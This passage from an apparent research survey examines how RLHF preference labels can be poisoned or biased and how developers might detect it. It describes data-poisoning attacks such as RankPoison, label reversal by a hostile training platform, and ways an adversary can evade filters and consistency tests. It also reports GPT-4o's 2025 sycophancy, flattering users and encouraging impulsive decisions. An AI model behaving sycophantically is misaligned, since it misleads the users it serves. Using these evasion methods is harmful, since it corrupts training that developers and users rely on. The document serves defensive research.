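P(a beats b) = σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b) + θₖ(δₐ − δ_b)),

where δ is 1 for a response with the feature in question and 0 otherwise, and θₖ is how strongly rater k favours the feature. Now add some number c to the reward of every response that has the feature, and subtract c from every rater's θ. The two changes cancel, and every probability stays the same. Ferrara and colleagues conclude that the votes can't reveal whether the feature is really worth something or all the raters share a bias towards it. An attacker who adds to the lean evenly creates a third explanation with the same labels, much like the adversary who labels from a consistent alternative reward.

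With unlimited labels, however, we could determine how much more one rater favours the feature than another, provided the dataset identifies its raters and enough of them judged the same comparisons. In a test with 60 simulated raters, the estimated biases correlated with the true ones at 0.95 for one feature and 0.98 for another. Such estimates could expose a few raters who favour a feature much more than everyone else does, but a rater who sincerely prefers long answers that strongly would stand out just as much.

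How the bias toward longer responses varies with length difference is a more promising signal. Honest annotators' preference for longer responses hardly changes as the difference grows, at least in MultiPref. RankPoison flips every eligible comparison above a cutoff in length difference. A developer who sorted nearly tied pairs by length difference would therefore see the longer response's win rate jump to 100% past a certain point, which is hard to explain as an annotator habit.

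An attacker could avoid the jump by spreading the flips across all gaps, which would make them look more like an ordinary habit but weaken the attack. Wang and colleagues also ran RankPoison without its preference for close pairs, flipping the labels with the largest length differences wherever they occurred, and answers grew by 53 tokens. In the "random" arm, which had the same budget but spread its flips evenly over the same comparisons, answers grew by 10 tokens, about four fifths less.

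Flips may also cluster in one type of question. In another version of the attack, Wang and colleagues flipped labels only on questions with the word "How". The trained model then wrote longer answers than the clean model on 70.2% of these questions and on 54.4% of the others. This pattern looks suspicious, but sincere raters might also prefer longer answers to "how" questions, which often call for step-by-step instructions. In a third version, the flips favoured exclamation marks, whose measured frequency rose from 1.7% to 76.3%. An honest explanation is harder to believe here, but only because of what we know about people's preferences.

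Inspecting the trained model is even less reliable than inspecting the labels, because random flips make the labels less informative and can also make a model depend more on length. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, trained reward models on HH-RLHF and found that the correlation between score and length rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 after 30% of them were flipped at random.

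### Users who rewarded flattery

Longer answers are mostly a nuisance, but sincere approval can also teach a model something worse. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time.

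According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, and that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses". The company called this an early assessment. Several changes had looked beneficial separately, so the ratings may not be the only cause of the flattery.

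None of the evaluations before release tracked flattery. Automated evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users. It began withdrawing the update three days later.

A thumbs-up rates a single response, but the same problem arises with comparisons. If a user sincerely prefers a flattering response to a frank one, the label is accurate when judged against what the user wants now, but may be flipped when judged against what the user would want a month later. In its first statement on the update, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI similarly said that it "focused too much on short-term feedback".

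Nobody in this account meant any harm, but a hostile group that wanted ChatGPT to flatter people could have submitted the same ratings, and the resulting model would have passed the same user trial. Better data collection would not easily have prevented either the unintended bias or the attack. *compar:IA* (2026), a paper on the French government's public site for comparing language models, attributes many such biases to ordinary human judgement rather than annotation errors, and describes them as hard to eliminate during data collection.

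### Raters who defended choices they had not made

Wu's main experiment with people suggests that a developer who suspects label tampering would often fail to detect it by asking raters whether they stand by their recorded choices. The experiment adapts a method from psychology for studying "choice blindness", the failure to notice that someone has replaced one's choice with another.

Wu recruited 50 people through Prolific, an online research platform, and gave each of them 20 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF. After half of the choices, Wu showed participants the response they had selected, alone on a new page, and asked them to explain the choice in writing. Four times per participant, Wu instead showed the response they had rejected, under a heading that labeled it as their choice. Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps and missed the other 91% (95% confidence interval: 86% to 94%).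 Thirty-nine participants missed all four of their swaps.

One participant chose an answer explaining that "morning star" refers to Venus. The page then showed the other answer in its place, which calls Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised it for being specific and accurate. In 42 cases, like this one, the written reason drew on the swapped-in response. In 71 cases, it was too vague to trace to either response. In 69, it described the response the participant had originally chosen, even though the participant hadn't reported anything wrong. Written reasons may therefore contain evidence of tampering that a simple confirmation would not.

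The experiment differs from ordinary annotation in ways that could affect the 91% figure. Most annotation projects don't ask for reasons, and many keep both responses on the screen, which might make a swap easier to spot. Participants were also sincere, both in their original choices and when they later endorsed the false labels the interface had introduced.

*LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* (Entezami and Naseh, 2025) describes an attack in which training software searches a customer's preference data for a chosen subject and reverses the labels it finds there. The test targeted hate speech. Reversing a quarter of the targeted labels lowered the accuracy of two reward models from 65.7% to 63.7% and from 66.7% to 65.6%. Reversing all of them lowered it only to 59.1% and 63.4%. Every rater could be honest and careful, and the corrupted labels would be spread across all of them.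 If the developer asked the raters to confirm their labels, Wu's result suggests that many would confirm the reversed ones.

### Whether intent matters

On one view, it doesn't matter to a developer whether a bias is deliberate. Training depends only on the labels, so a bias towards longer responses has the same effect whether it comes from habit or malice, and the same correction should remove it. Wu takes this view of raters who notice a swap but say nothing, calling the difference between them and unaware raters "immaterial for the pipeline".

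Ferrara and colleagues' method corrects for rater bias without considering motive. It adds a bias term to the DPO loss, which becomes −log σ(z + θΔ), where z is the language model's implied margin in favour of the winner and Δ is 1 if only the winner has the feature raters favour, −1 if only the loser has it, and 0 otherwise. If raters favour length, the model learns less when a long response beats a short one, because the bias term accounts for part of the win, and more when the short one wins. On MultiPref this removed about half of the increase in response length that ordinary DPO had caused. A single θ for the whole dataset worked about as well as one for each rater. The developer has to decide whether the preference is unwanted, since that can't be determined from the votes. But the developer doesn't have to find out where the preference came from, and so avoids accusing innocent people.

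This correction works only for features that the developer names. When Ferrara and colleagues planted two biases and named one, the other stayed in the model. A single θ also captures only an average. Suppose an attacker strengthens the lean towards length by 0.9 on a tenth of the prompts and weakens it by 0.1 on the rest. The average doesn't change, so the fitted θ will hardly move, and the model will still learn to write longer answers on the attacker's chosen subject. The test with simulated raters included a similar split by design, with a third of the raters leaning against one of the features. The fitted correction was 0.62 to 0.68 although the average bias was 1.13, and part of the bias remained in the model.

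The opposing position, based on cases like these, is that an adversary can study the correction, evade it and move to a rare subject that nobody is monitoring, whereas a bias stays where it is. If raters favour long answers this month, they will probably favour them next month, so a developer can reuse the same estimate. An estimate of an adversary's behaviour may be out of date as soon as the adversary learns about it. RankPoison shows how an attack can evade a filter. Wang and colleagues tried discarding the 5% of training examples with the highest loss, meaning those whose labels disagreed most with the model's predictions. The share of longer answers fell only from 73.1% to 65.3%, and harmful answers rose from 9.9% to 12.0%. The filter worked poorly because RankPoison deliberately reverses close calls, which raises the loss very little.

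But biases are less stable than this position implies. Wu cites earlier choice-blindness research in which people were shown a face they had rejected as if they had chosen it, and then favoured that face in later choices. Raters may also change their habits when instructions change, or when they learn which answers a reviewer rejects. Even a constant bias can suddenly do more damage. Users may have enjoyed flattery just as much before April 2025, but OpenAI's training relied less on their approval then. Some adversaries also don't adapt. RankPoison selects the labels to flip only once and never responds to a defence, so a developer who repaired those labels would stop the attack.

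The choice of training method should depend on whether the source of the errors will react to the defence. Intent is a rough guide to whether it will. Intent matters more directly outside training, since clearer instructions to raters can't stop a platform from reversing their labels afterwards.

### Adaptation as evidence of intent

If adversaries tend to react to a developer's corrections and biases tend not to, a reaction is some evidence of an adversary. Suppose a developer starts correcting for length and the next batch of labels favours bullet points instead. This shift would be more likely with an adversary than without one, but honest raters could also cause it, since they may choose based on formatting once the model's answers are all of similar length.

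The shift can appear even when the labels haven't changed. Ferrara and colleagues tested an older length correction at its published strength on MultiPref. Answers shrank sharply to 138 tokens, and 70% contained Markdown formatting, compared with 62% under ordinary DPO. Both versions learned from the same fixed set of votes, but a developer watching only the model might think that an attacker had switched from length to formatting. Evidence that an attacker has adapted therefore has to come from new labels.

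A randomized warning would give better evidence. The developer could tell a random half of the raters that reviewers will check for length bias, and give both halves the same kinds of comparison. A change in the model or in public taste would affect both halves, so if only the warned half developed a new bias, the warning probably caused it. Honest raters might respond to the warning by paying more attention to length and less to everything else, but this distraction should mostly make their other choices more random. A strong new bias that served the same goal as the old one would be harder to explain as an honest mistake. The test requires a record of which half each label came from, but not which rater.

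Even then the evidence might be weak, because sabotage may be rare. If one dataset in 100 has a saboteur, and such a shift appears in half of the sabotaged datasets and 5% of the honest ones, then a dataset that shows the shift has only about a 9% chance of being sabotaged. The absence of a shift is no more conclusive, since a patient attacker can ignore the warning and a hostile platform can alter both halves in the same way. Collection for HH-RLHF ended years ago, so there is no new batch of labels to check for a reaction.

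## What statistical tests on comparisons can detect

HH-RLHF will never have a new batch of labels, so anyone who suspects sabotage has to work with the existing ones. No test on them can catch an adversary whose labels follow a Bradley–Terry model of their own, such as the one who gave a bonus to a bank. But many errors and attacks produce labels that don't fit any such model, and a test can measure the misfit.

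Most of these tests check whether margins add up, as the Bradley–Terry model requires. If response A beats B by a margin of 1 and B beats C by 2, then A must beat C by 3. Win rates among three or more responses to the same prompt can violate this rule, and the tests differ mainly in how they measure the violation.

### A worked example with three responses

Suppose honest raters prefer A to B 80% of the time and B to C 80% of the time. Each log-odds margin is then 1.39, and the two add to 2.77, so A beats C 94.1% of the time. Random flips at a rate of 10% turn each win rate p into 0.8p + 0.1, which gives observed rates of 74%, 74% and 85.3%. A developer who saw only the two rates of 74% would infer margins of 1.05 each, add them, and expect A to beat C 89.0% of the time. The observed rate of 85.3% is 3.7 points lower.

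The gap appears because random flips affect easy comparisons as often as hard ones. Under Bradley–Terry alone, the worse response wins only 0.7% of the time at a margin of 5. With 10% random flips it wins 10.5% of the time, and the rate stays above 10% however large the margin. Temperature noise has no such floor because it divides every margin by T. The divided margins remain additive, so the data look like an ordinary Bradley–Terry dataset with rewards divided by T.

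| What produced the labels | A over B | B over C | A over C | Bradley–Terry prediction for A over C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest raters | 80.0% | 80.0% | 94.1% | 94.1% |
| 10% random flips, or 10% inverting saboteurs | 74.0% | 74.0% | 85.3% | 89.0% |
| Temperature T = 2 for everyone | 66.7% | 66.7% | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| Half the raters at T = 0.5, half at T = 2 | 80.4% | 80.4% | 89.8% | 94.4% |
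| An adversary who lowers A against B only | 35.1% | 80.0% | 94.1% | 68.4% |
| An adversary who raises B against everything | 35.1% | 96.7% | 94.1% | 94.1% |

A gap between the last two columns is grounds to reject the Bradley–Terry model, but it doesn't show what caused the misfit. Careless raters and saboteurs who invert their labels both produce a gap of 3.7 points. A crowd that mixes careful and hurried raters produces a larger gap of 4.6 points, even with no flips beyond temperature noise.

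Both adversaries in the table shift the margin between A and B by 2 to make B beat A. The clumsy adversary changes only the labels on that pair, which leaves a gap of 26 points. If the other two rates were known, about 20 labels on A and C would usually be enough to detect this gap. The careful adversary removes the gap by also raising B against C by the same amount.

Detecting a 10% flip rate takes far more data. Even if the developer knows the first two win rates exactly, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting the flips needs roughly 600 to 700 labels on the third pair, depending on how one estimates the variance. If the developer has to estimate all three rates, the test needs about 1,300 labels per pair, or 3,900 in total. If the true margins between neighbours are 2 instead of 1.39, the gap grows to 5.9 points, and the test needs only 150 to 230 labels on the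 third pair when the other two rates are known.

If the developer is willing to assume random flips, the same three rates give an estimate of ε. Let b be the amount by which each neighbouring pair's win rate exceeds one half, and a the corresponding amount for A and C. Then

(1 − 2ε)² = 4ab² / (2b − a).

With b = 0.24 and a = 0.353, the right-hand side is 0.64, so ε is either 10% or 90%. But two margins and a flip rate can always fit three win rates, at least when the gap has the right sign, so the calculation can't test the assumption it relies on. For the crowd of careful and hurried raters, it gives a flip rate of 8%. A fourth response would help, because three margins and one flip rate would then have to fit six win rates.

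### Estimating the share of saboteurs

Suh and colleagues estimate η, the honest share of the crowd, by checking which of a rater's answers occur together, rather than by looking for a floor. Their method therefore doesn't work on anonymous comparisons.

Pairs of answers are not enough in general to recover a mixture's parameters, so the method also uses triples. It arranges the frequencies of the triples in a three-dimensional table and recovers η by splitting that table into simpler parts.

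The method also needs a very long list of answers from each rater. In its simulations, the team took η as known, and with 1,000 items a rater would have to judge about 20,700 pairs to complete one list.

When a fraction η of raters are honest and the rest are saboteurs, the number of labels needed to find the top items is multiplied by 1/(2η − 1)² if η is known. Suh and colleagues' guarantee for unknown η squares this factor. With 90% honest raters the factor rises only from 1.6 to 2.4, but with 60% it rises from 25 to 625, and with 55% from 100 to 10,000. The guarantee also requires more labels when η is unknown because the number grows with the inverse fourth power of the quality gap between the last item in the top group and the first one outside it, instead of the inverse square. The larger figures are upper bounds, and a better method may exist, but Suh and colleagues conjecture that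 any method that first estimates η and then ranks the items needs these extra labels.

Even with perfect data, the estimate applies only to raters who invert every comparison. A saboteur who inverts only the comparisons about a bank, while answering honestly on cooking and history, produces labels that look almost entirely honest.

### Testing a whole set of responses at once

With more than three responses, a developer can pool the gaps across all of them. *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model* (Makur and Singh, 2024) presents a test that checks whether any Bradley–Terry model could have produced the labels, given n items and k labels for each pair. The test first estimates a score for each item. For each pair, it then estimates the squared difference between the actual win rate and the one the scores imply. It adds up these estimates and rejects the model if the total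 is too large.

The test needs at least two labels per pair, and its formula drops any pair that has only one. Suppose a response wins its only comparison against another. That label is consistent with a win rate of 60% or 95%, and its squared distance from the prediction mostly reflects chance. With two or more labels, the test can use how often they agree to remove the part of that distance due to chance.

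Makur and Singh measure misfit by the typical difference, across pairs, between the true win rates and those of the nearest Bradley–Terry model. They prove that the smallest misfit their test reliably detects shrinks as 1/√(nk), and that no test can improve on this by more than a constant factor when every pair has been compared. The guarantee holds in the worst case, so it covers every misfit of that size, including ones an opponent designed to be hard to find.

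In the three-response example, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry model spreads the 3.7-point gap over all three pairs and is off by about 1.8 points on each. If 100 responses to one prompt had a typical misfit of 1.8 points and the unknown constant were 1, the test would need a k of about 31. Makur and Singh count "A against B" and "B against A" as separate comparisons, so the test would need about 300,000 labels for a single prompt, compared with 169,352 in all of HH-RLHF. It would need fewer if the responses varied more in quality.

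The test works on a random selection of pairs, provided each item is compared with a few multiples of log n others, the comparisons connect all the items, and no win rate is too close to 0 or 1. It gives no information about pairs that nobody compared.

Counting the two orders separately can also detect position bias, if the order records which response appeared on the left. Annotators who sometimes click the left-hand response regardless of its content will fail the test without any malice, because A's win rate on the left and B's win rate on the left will add up to more than 100%. An adversary who raises B against every other response will pass at any sample size, because the test checks whether *some* Bradley–Terry model fits, not whether the honest one does.

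### Cycles and the HodgeRank decomposition

The most familiar sign of inconsistent preferences is a cycle, in which the majority prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Kendall and Smith introduced a test that counts cycles in 1940, but it is a poor way to find the errors discussed here. Random flips at a rate below one half move every win rate towards 50% but not past it, so given enough labels they never create a majority cycle. The clumsy adversary in the table doesn't create one either, because the majority there prefers B to A, A to C and B to C, which is a consistent order.

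Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, developed a finer measure, known as HodgeRank. It starts with a number for each compared pair that says how strongly raters prefer one item to the other. Think of these numbers as flows along the edges of a network whose nodes are the items. HodgeRank splits the flow into three parts:

- The gradient part comes from a single score for each item, as in a ranking.
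- The curl part goes round triangles, such as A to B to C and back to A.
- The harmonic part goes round longer loops that cannot be broken down into triangles.

An ordinary least-squares fit gives the gradient part, and the residual is the sum of the other two parts. If the flows are log-odds, Bradley–Terry data have only a gradient part.

For the labels with 10% random flips, the log-odds are 1.05, 1.05 and 1.76. Summing them around the triangle gives 1.05 + 1.05 − 1.76 = 0.33, up to rounding, whereas honest labels would give 0. HodgeRank assigns a third of this sum to each edge as curl, and the remaining scores put A 0.93 above B and B 0.93 above C. HodgeRank therefore detects a misfit that cycle counting misses.

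Jiang and colleagues call the size of the remainder a "certificate of reliability" for the ranking. A remainder with a large curl part and a small harmonic part suggests that the broad order is sound but that items ranked close together may be in the wrong order. In their example, a crowd of gourmets can't agree on how to rank hamburgers, hot dogs and pizza, or how to rank caviar, foie gras and truffles, but nearly all of them prefer the second group to the first.

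The harmonic part can also come from missing comparisons. According to *Analysis of Crowdsourced Sampling Strategies for HodgeRank with Sparse Random Graphs* (2015), avoiding this kind of inconsistency with randomly chosen pairs generally takes on the order of n^(3/2) samples for n responses, or roughly 1,000 of the 4,950 possible pairs for 100 responses.

Singh and Davidov (2026), in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*, built a formal test by working out how large the remainder should be when only chance is at work. In one simulation, they compared every pair among 30 items ten times, for 4,350 comparisons in all, and planted two overlapping cycles. Their test detected the problem 82% of the time, while counting cycles detected it 8% of the time, barely above a 5% false-alarm rate. The theory and simulations are for comparisons that report a strength of preference, such as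 a score difference, so the same number of win-or-lose labels would give a developer less information.

The overall test can miss small attacks on large datasets. If the number of cyclic triangles grows more slowly than the number of items, the test eventually has no power to find them as the dataset grows, because ordinary noise from all the other pairs hides them. A developer can do better by testing only a suspicious subset. But when Singh and Davidov ran their test on only the six suspicious items among 200, with a third of all pairs compared once each, it found the problem only 31% of the time.

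The other result is that when each pair is compared only once, a noisy but consistent dataset can look the same as an inconsistent one with little noise. Singh and Davidov work around this by estimating the noise from items they assume to be clean. An adversary who had also corrupted those items would raise the noise estimate and make the suspicious subset look normal.

A rejection is weak evidence of wrongdoing. When Singh and Davidov applied the test to nine seasons of professional basketball in the United States, it rejected a consistent order of teams in every season. They identified 12 of the 30 teams as part of a cycle in the 2023–24 season. Such cycles can occur without match-fixing, because one team's style of play may suit it against some opponents and not others. Similarly, Jiang and colleagues point out that a majority can have cyclic preferences even when each member is consistent,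 and that one person who weighs several criteria can have them too.

Some methods also use the cyclic part to find individual bad comparisons. *HodgeRank with Information Maximization for Crowdsourced Pairwise Ranking Aggregation* (2017) proposes explaining the cycles with as few altered comparisons as possible and treating those comparisons as outliers. This could not identify the comparison altered by the adversary who lowers A against B in the table, because with only three responses, changing any one of the three edges removes the inconsistency equally well. With a fourth response D, the triangle A–B–D would also be inconsistent while A–C–D and B–C–D would be consistent, which points to the edge between A and B.

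Ma, Xu and colleagues (2022) prove in *A Tale of HodgeRank and Spectral Method* that an adversary with complete information can make HodgeRank return a ranking of the adversary's choice. In *Sequential Manipulation against Rank Aggregation* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2024), an attacker who can only add fabricated comparisons during collection still changes the ranking.

### Locating the corrupted pairs

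*CURATRON* (Nguyen, Naresh and Tulabandhula, 2024) makes the strongest claim of any of these methods, that comparisons alone can reveal which pairs an adversary has corrupted. It puts the log-odds for every pair of responses in a square table. Under Bradley–Terry, the entry in row i and column j is the reward of i minus the reward of j, so any two rows differ only by a constant. The table therefore has rank 2, meaning that two lists of numbers are enough to generate all of it. If an adversary alters a few entries, the table becomes the sum of a rank-2 table and a table that is mostly zeros. Robust principal component analysis, an existing technique, can separate the two, and the nonzero entries of the mostly-zero table mark the corrupted pairs.

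This method, like the search for the fewest altered comparisons that explain the cycles, relies on the tendency of chosen flips to concentrate on particular pairs. Random flips shift nearly every entry of the table, so they raise its rank without making a few entries stand out.

The guarantee requires the corruption to be very sparse. No response may have d or more corrupted pairs unless d is below

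n / (512 μ² r),

where n is the number of responses, r is the rank and μ measures how unevenly the information is spread over the rows. For Bradley–Terry data r is 2, and μ is at least 1, so the limit is at most n/1,024. To allow even one corrupted pair per response, a developer would need more than 1,024 responses to the same prompt. Because μ grows with the most extreme reward, the number rises to several thousand if the rewards follow a bell curve. The guarantee also calls for billions of labels on each pair at that size. Constants in such proofs are usually pessimistic, and the method may work well outside the range that the proof covers.

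Experiments suggest that the method works under favourable conditions. Nguyen and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo rank 15 responses to a request for a travel blog about Hawaii, and built a table of win rates from the ranking. When they altered 10% of the pairs at random, the method recovered the original table exactly. When another 10% of the pairs were missing, the error was about 1%. With no pairs missing, the method could handle 40% corruption after they added 15 imaginary responses that were worse than all the real ones. But the win rates came straight from a formula, as if every pair had unlimited labels, and the corruption fell on random pairs.

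In a larger test on 80 prompts, the simulated adversary inserted five dismissive responses per prompt, such as "That's not my responsibility", and raised their win rates. After DPO training on the corrupted data, a model's answers were about a tenth as long as those of a model trained on the original data, and they never beat a reference model's. A model trained after the repair won 10.8% of the time, compared with 8.2% for the one trained on the original data. The corrupted tables all had visibly higher rank than the clean ones, so the adversary made no attempt to stay consistent.

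An adversary who changes the labels consistently would defeat the method. Raising one response by the same margin against all the others alters a whole row and a whole column of the table, but the table still has rank 2. The method would therefore recover the altered reward instead of the true one. If the adversary had missed a few pairs, the method might flag those honest entries as corrupted.

Nguyen and colleagues suggest using the flagged comparisons to identify malicious raters, which requires a record of who judged each pair because the method flags pairs of responses rather than raters. They also warn that the method may misidentify minority groups as adversaries, and recommend reviewing what it removes.

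### Why the tests rarely apply to language-model data

All the tests that look for inconsistent margins need responses that are each compared with several others. In most preference datasets, a prompt has two responses and one comparison between them. Whatever the true win rate of that pair, some margin explains it perfectly, and there is no third response to check that margin against. Singh and Davidov prove more generally that if the comparisons form a tree, a network without loops, the remainder is exactly zero and their test can't detect anything. A dataset like HH-RLHF is mostly a collection of separate trees with one comparison each.

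More labels on the same pair don't add a loop. MultiPref has four labels per comparison, which helps to measure disagreement, but four labels on A and B can't be used to test whether margins add up. Scoring each response and converting the scores into preferences, as one can with HelpSteer2, doesn't help either, because numbers always have an order and so the preferences can't form a cycle. Nguyen and colleagues looked for public data in which several raters had compared many responses to the same prompt, but found none that suited them and used GPT-4's ratings instead.

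A fitted reward model links one prompt to another by assuming that similar responses have similar rewards. A developer could train one on half of the data, sort the other half by predicted margin, and check whether the error rate levels off at the largest margins instead of continuing to fall. This version of the test for a flip floor depends on the model being right, because an overconfident reward model also makes more errors than it predicts at large margins, even on perfect labels.

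It is also possible to make the opposite mistake and miss a real error floor. If 10% of the training labels are flipped at random, a response that everyone prefers will win only 90% of its comparisons, and a model that fits this rate will give it a margin of 2.2. Bradley–Terry predicts 10% errors at that margin, so there seems to be no floor.

Small attacks are also hard to detect because they change so few labels. The bank adversary needed about 230 flips in a dataset the size of HH-RLHF. If all of them went against the reward model's predictions, the overall rate of disagreement would rise by 0.14 percentage points. The ordinary sampling error in that rate is about 0.11 points, so a developer would struggle to notice the change even if they knew what the rate should have been.

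Even with one label per pair, these tests could be useful if a developer collected three responses per prompt and compared all three pairs. Under any Bradley–Terry model with independent labels, the loop "A beats B, B beats C, C beats A" is as likely as its reverse. In the three-response example, each has a probability of 3.8% with honest labels. With 10% random flips, the probabilities are 8.1% and 5.8%. If the developer could roughly rank the responses beforehand, for example by using models of known quality to write them, about 2,000 such prompts would be enough to detect the difference. The tests would still miss an adversary who labels from a consistent reward, because the two loops would again be equally likely.

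## What rater identities, repeated questions and trusted labels add

An adversary who labels according to a consistent reward passes every test of whether margins add up, however many responses each prompt has. A developer who is still collecting data can also ask a rater the same question twice, record who gave each label, or have a trusted person answer some of the same questions. Each of these resolves an ambiguity that anonymous labels leave, but none reveals a rater's motive.

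### Asking the same rater twice

As before, a label scores +1 for the first response and −1 for the second, μ is the average score, and the persistent disagreement τ is the variance between raters' own mean scores. A rater with mean score m chooses the first response with probability (1 + m)/2. If that rater answers twice, and the second answer doesn't depend on the first, the two answers differ with probability

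2 × (1 + m)/2 × (1 − m)/2 = (1 − m²)/2.

The average of m² over all raters is μ² + τ, so raters contradict themselves with probability (1 − μ² − τ)/2. Labels from two different raters differ with probability (1 − μ²)/2. Subtracting one from the other gives

disagreement between raters − disagreement within a rater = τ/2.

Saravanan and colleagues prove this identity, which lets a developer measure τ, a quantity that anonymous labels can't determine.

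When the labels on a comparison split evenly, two different raters disagree half the time, whatever the reason for the split. If everyone wavers, raters also contradict themselves half the time when asked again, so the gap between the two rates is zero and τ = 0. If half the raters firmly prefer each response, nobody changes their answer, so the gap is 50 points and τ = 1. If nobody has a preference and everyone picks at random, the gap is zero again, so repeated questions can't distinguish wavering from indifference. Adding a "no preference" button makes it possible to tell them apart, because the share of raters who press it measures indifference directly.

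The same calculation separates some of the crowds that produced a win rate of 74% from an honest rate of 80%.

| Crowd | Disagreement between two raters | Disagreement within one rater | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every rater slips 10% of the time | 38.5% | 38.5% | 0 |
| 20% have no preference and toss a coin | 38.5% | 35.6% | 2.9 points |
| 10% invert their preferences to do harm | 38.5% | 32.0% | 6.5 points |
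| 10% sincerely hold the opposite preferences | 38.5% | 32.0% | 6.5 points |

If the developer already knows how often different raters disagree, about 340 repeated questions would usually be enough to distinguish slips made by all raters from sabotage by 10% of them. No number of repeats would distinguish the saboteurs from the sincere minority.

Measuring τ separately for each comparison takes a lot of data. The guarantee in Saravanan and colleagues' paper requires about 15,000 repeated pairs of answers on a single comparison to determine reliably whether τ is above or below a threshold 0.1 away. That bound is conservative, but even a standard sampling calculation gives about 400. A developer would therefore have to pool repeats from many comparisons, which gives only the average τ and could hide a small group of saboteurs who target a single subject.

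The identity also assumes that raters don't remember their first answer. Someone who remembers it and wants to seem consistent will repeat it, which makes τ look larger than it is.

### Consistency as a check on individual raters

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, compare auditing a preference rater's labels against an expert's with auditing them against the rater's own earlier answers. In their model, a rater reads each comparison carefully with some probability and otherwise picks at random. They show that self-consistency checks can need fewer samples than expert checks, because careful people often disagree with one another.

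Suppose careful raters split 70–30 on every comparison, but each gives the same answer when asked again. A careful rater agrees with an expert from the same population 58% of the time, while someone who tosses a coin agrees 50% of the time. Telling these rates apart takes about 240 checks. If five questions are repeated, the careful rater matches all five earlier answers, while the coin-tosser has only a 3% chance of doing so.

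But a saboteur who follows a fixed rule, such as always choosing the answer that recommends a certain bank, would also pass all five. Liu, Wang and colleagues say they don't assume bad intent, and they model a poor rater as someone who saves effort. An expert check might expose a saboteur. In the 70–30 example, a rater who reversed every answer would agree with the expert 42% of the time, below the 50% expected from random answers, but a sincere member of the minority could score just as low.

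Most preference datasets contain no repeated questions, so Ghafouri and colleagues looked for near-repeats. They used a language model to measure how similar prompts were in meaning, then collected pairs of similar prompts that the same rater had scored. They called a pair inconsistent if its scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. In PRISM, 19.9% of 683 pairs were inconsistent, compared with 35.7% of 673 pairs in PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful prompts are.

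Some of the changes are hard to explain as shifts of opinion. One PRISM rater scored the same reply to "Hello" three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100. In PluriHarms, one rater gave a harm score of 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls, and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing.

Removing the least consistent raters can shift the labels in one direction. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average than the less consistent half, so filtering out the inconsistent raters changed the majority harm label on 18.6% of prompts. Some of the 13-point difference may come from the scale, since a person who rates nearly everything above 90 can't easily contradict themselves by 15 points. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering produces a better reward model.

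These checks miss raters who consistently read the question differently from everyone else. To find such raters, they recommend interviews and methods from psychometrics, such as checking whether groups of raters respond differently to particular items. The checks would also miss a saboteur who follows a steady rule, so a developer should look for raters whose answers are unusual on one subject, as well as raters whose answers change.

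### Weighting raters by their record

A developer who knows which rater gave each label can estimate how reliable each rater is and weight their labels accordingly. Most methods for this descend from a model that Dawid and Skene published in 1979. It gives each rater a table showing how likely they are to give each answer, depending on which answer is correct. *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (Traganitis and Giannakis, 2021) describes the model as assuming that each rater's behaviour stays constant and that raters' errors are independent given the correct answer.

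The usual fitting method, expectation maximization, doesn't require knowing the correct answers in advance. It starts with a guess at them, estimates each rater's error rates from that guess, and uses those rates to improve the guess. It repeats the last two steps until the estimates settle.

Gupta and Narayanan (2018) apply the idea to comparisons in *Inferring object rankings based on noisy pairwise comparisons from multiple annotators*. Each rater k has one flip probability rₖ, and each of their labels adds log((1 − rₖ)/rₖ) to the log-odds that the response they chose is the correct one. This weight is 2.2 for a rater who is wrong 10% of the time and 0 for one who chooses at random. It is −2.2 for a rater who is wrong 90% of the time, so the model reverses their labels, which are then as informative as those of the rater who is wrong 10% of the time.

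Weighting votes by each rater's flip rate can overturn a majority. Suppose a rater with a flip rate of 10% prefers response A, while raters with flip rates of 30% and 90% prefer B. A majority vote chooses B. The model adds 2.2 to the log-odds of A for the first rater's vote, subtracts 0.8 for the second's, and adds 2.2 for the third's because that rater is usually wrong and chose B. If A and B were equally likely to be correct beforehand, A now has a 97% probability of being correct.

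*Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting* (Chen, Bennett and colleagues, 2013) introduced Crowd-BT, which combines this kind of rater model with Bradley–Terry. It applies Suh and colleagues' formula for a crowd that contains saboteurs to each rater separately, so η becomes the chance that a particular rater answers as an honest one would. A rater with η = 1 follows Bradley–Terry, one with η = 0.5 provides no information, and one with η = 0 always inverts the honest answer. Rater identities therefore make it possible to detect a saboteur who inverts answers and to learn from that rater's labels.

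The mirror-image problem remains, because the comparisons alone still don't show which group is honest. Traganitis and Giannakis face the same problem with their method, which looks for adversaries in the pattern of agreement between raters. For questions with two possible answers, the method can in principle separate as few as five honest raters from any number of adversaries, provided the adversaries don't see the honest answers. It needs either one trusted rater or an honest majority to decide which group is honest. It also assumes that honest raters err independently, which would be false if they shared a habit such as favouring long answers.

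Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, describe a related difficulty with labels from chatbot users. They propose showing users responses from a stronger and a weaker model, since attentive users should prefer the stronger one more often. If attentive users choose it with probability μⱼ, a user with attentiveness ηⱼ between 0 and 1 chooses it with probability

1/2 + ηⱼ(μⱼ − 1/2).

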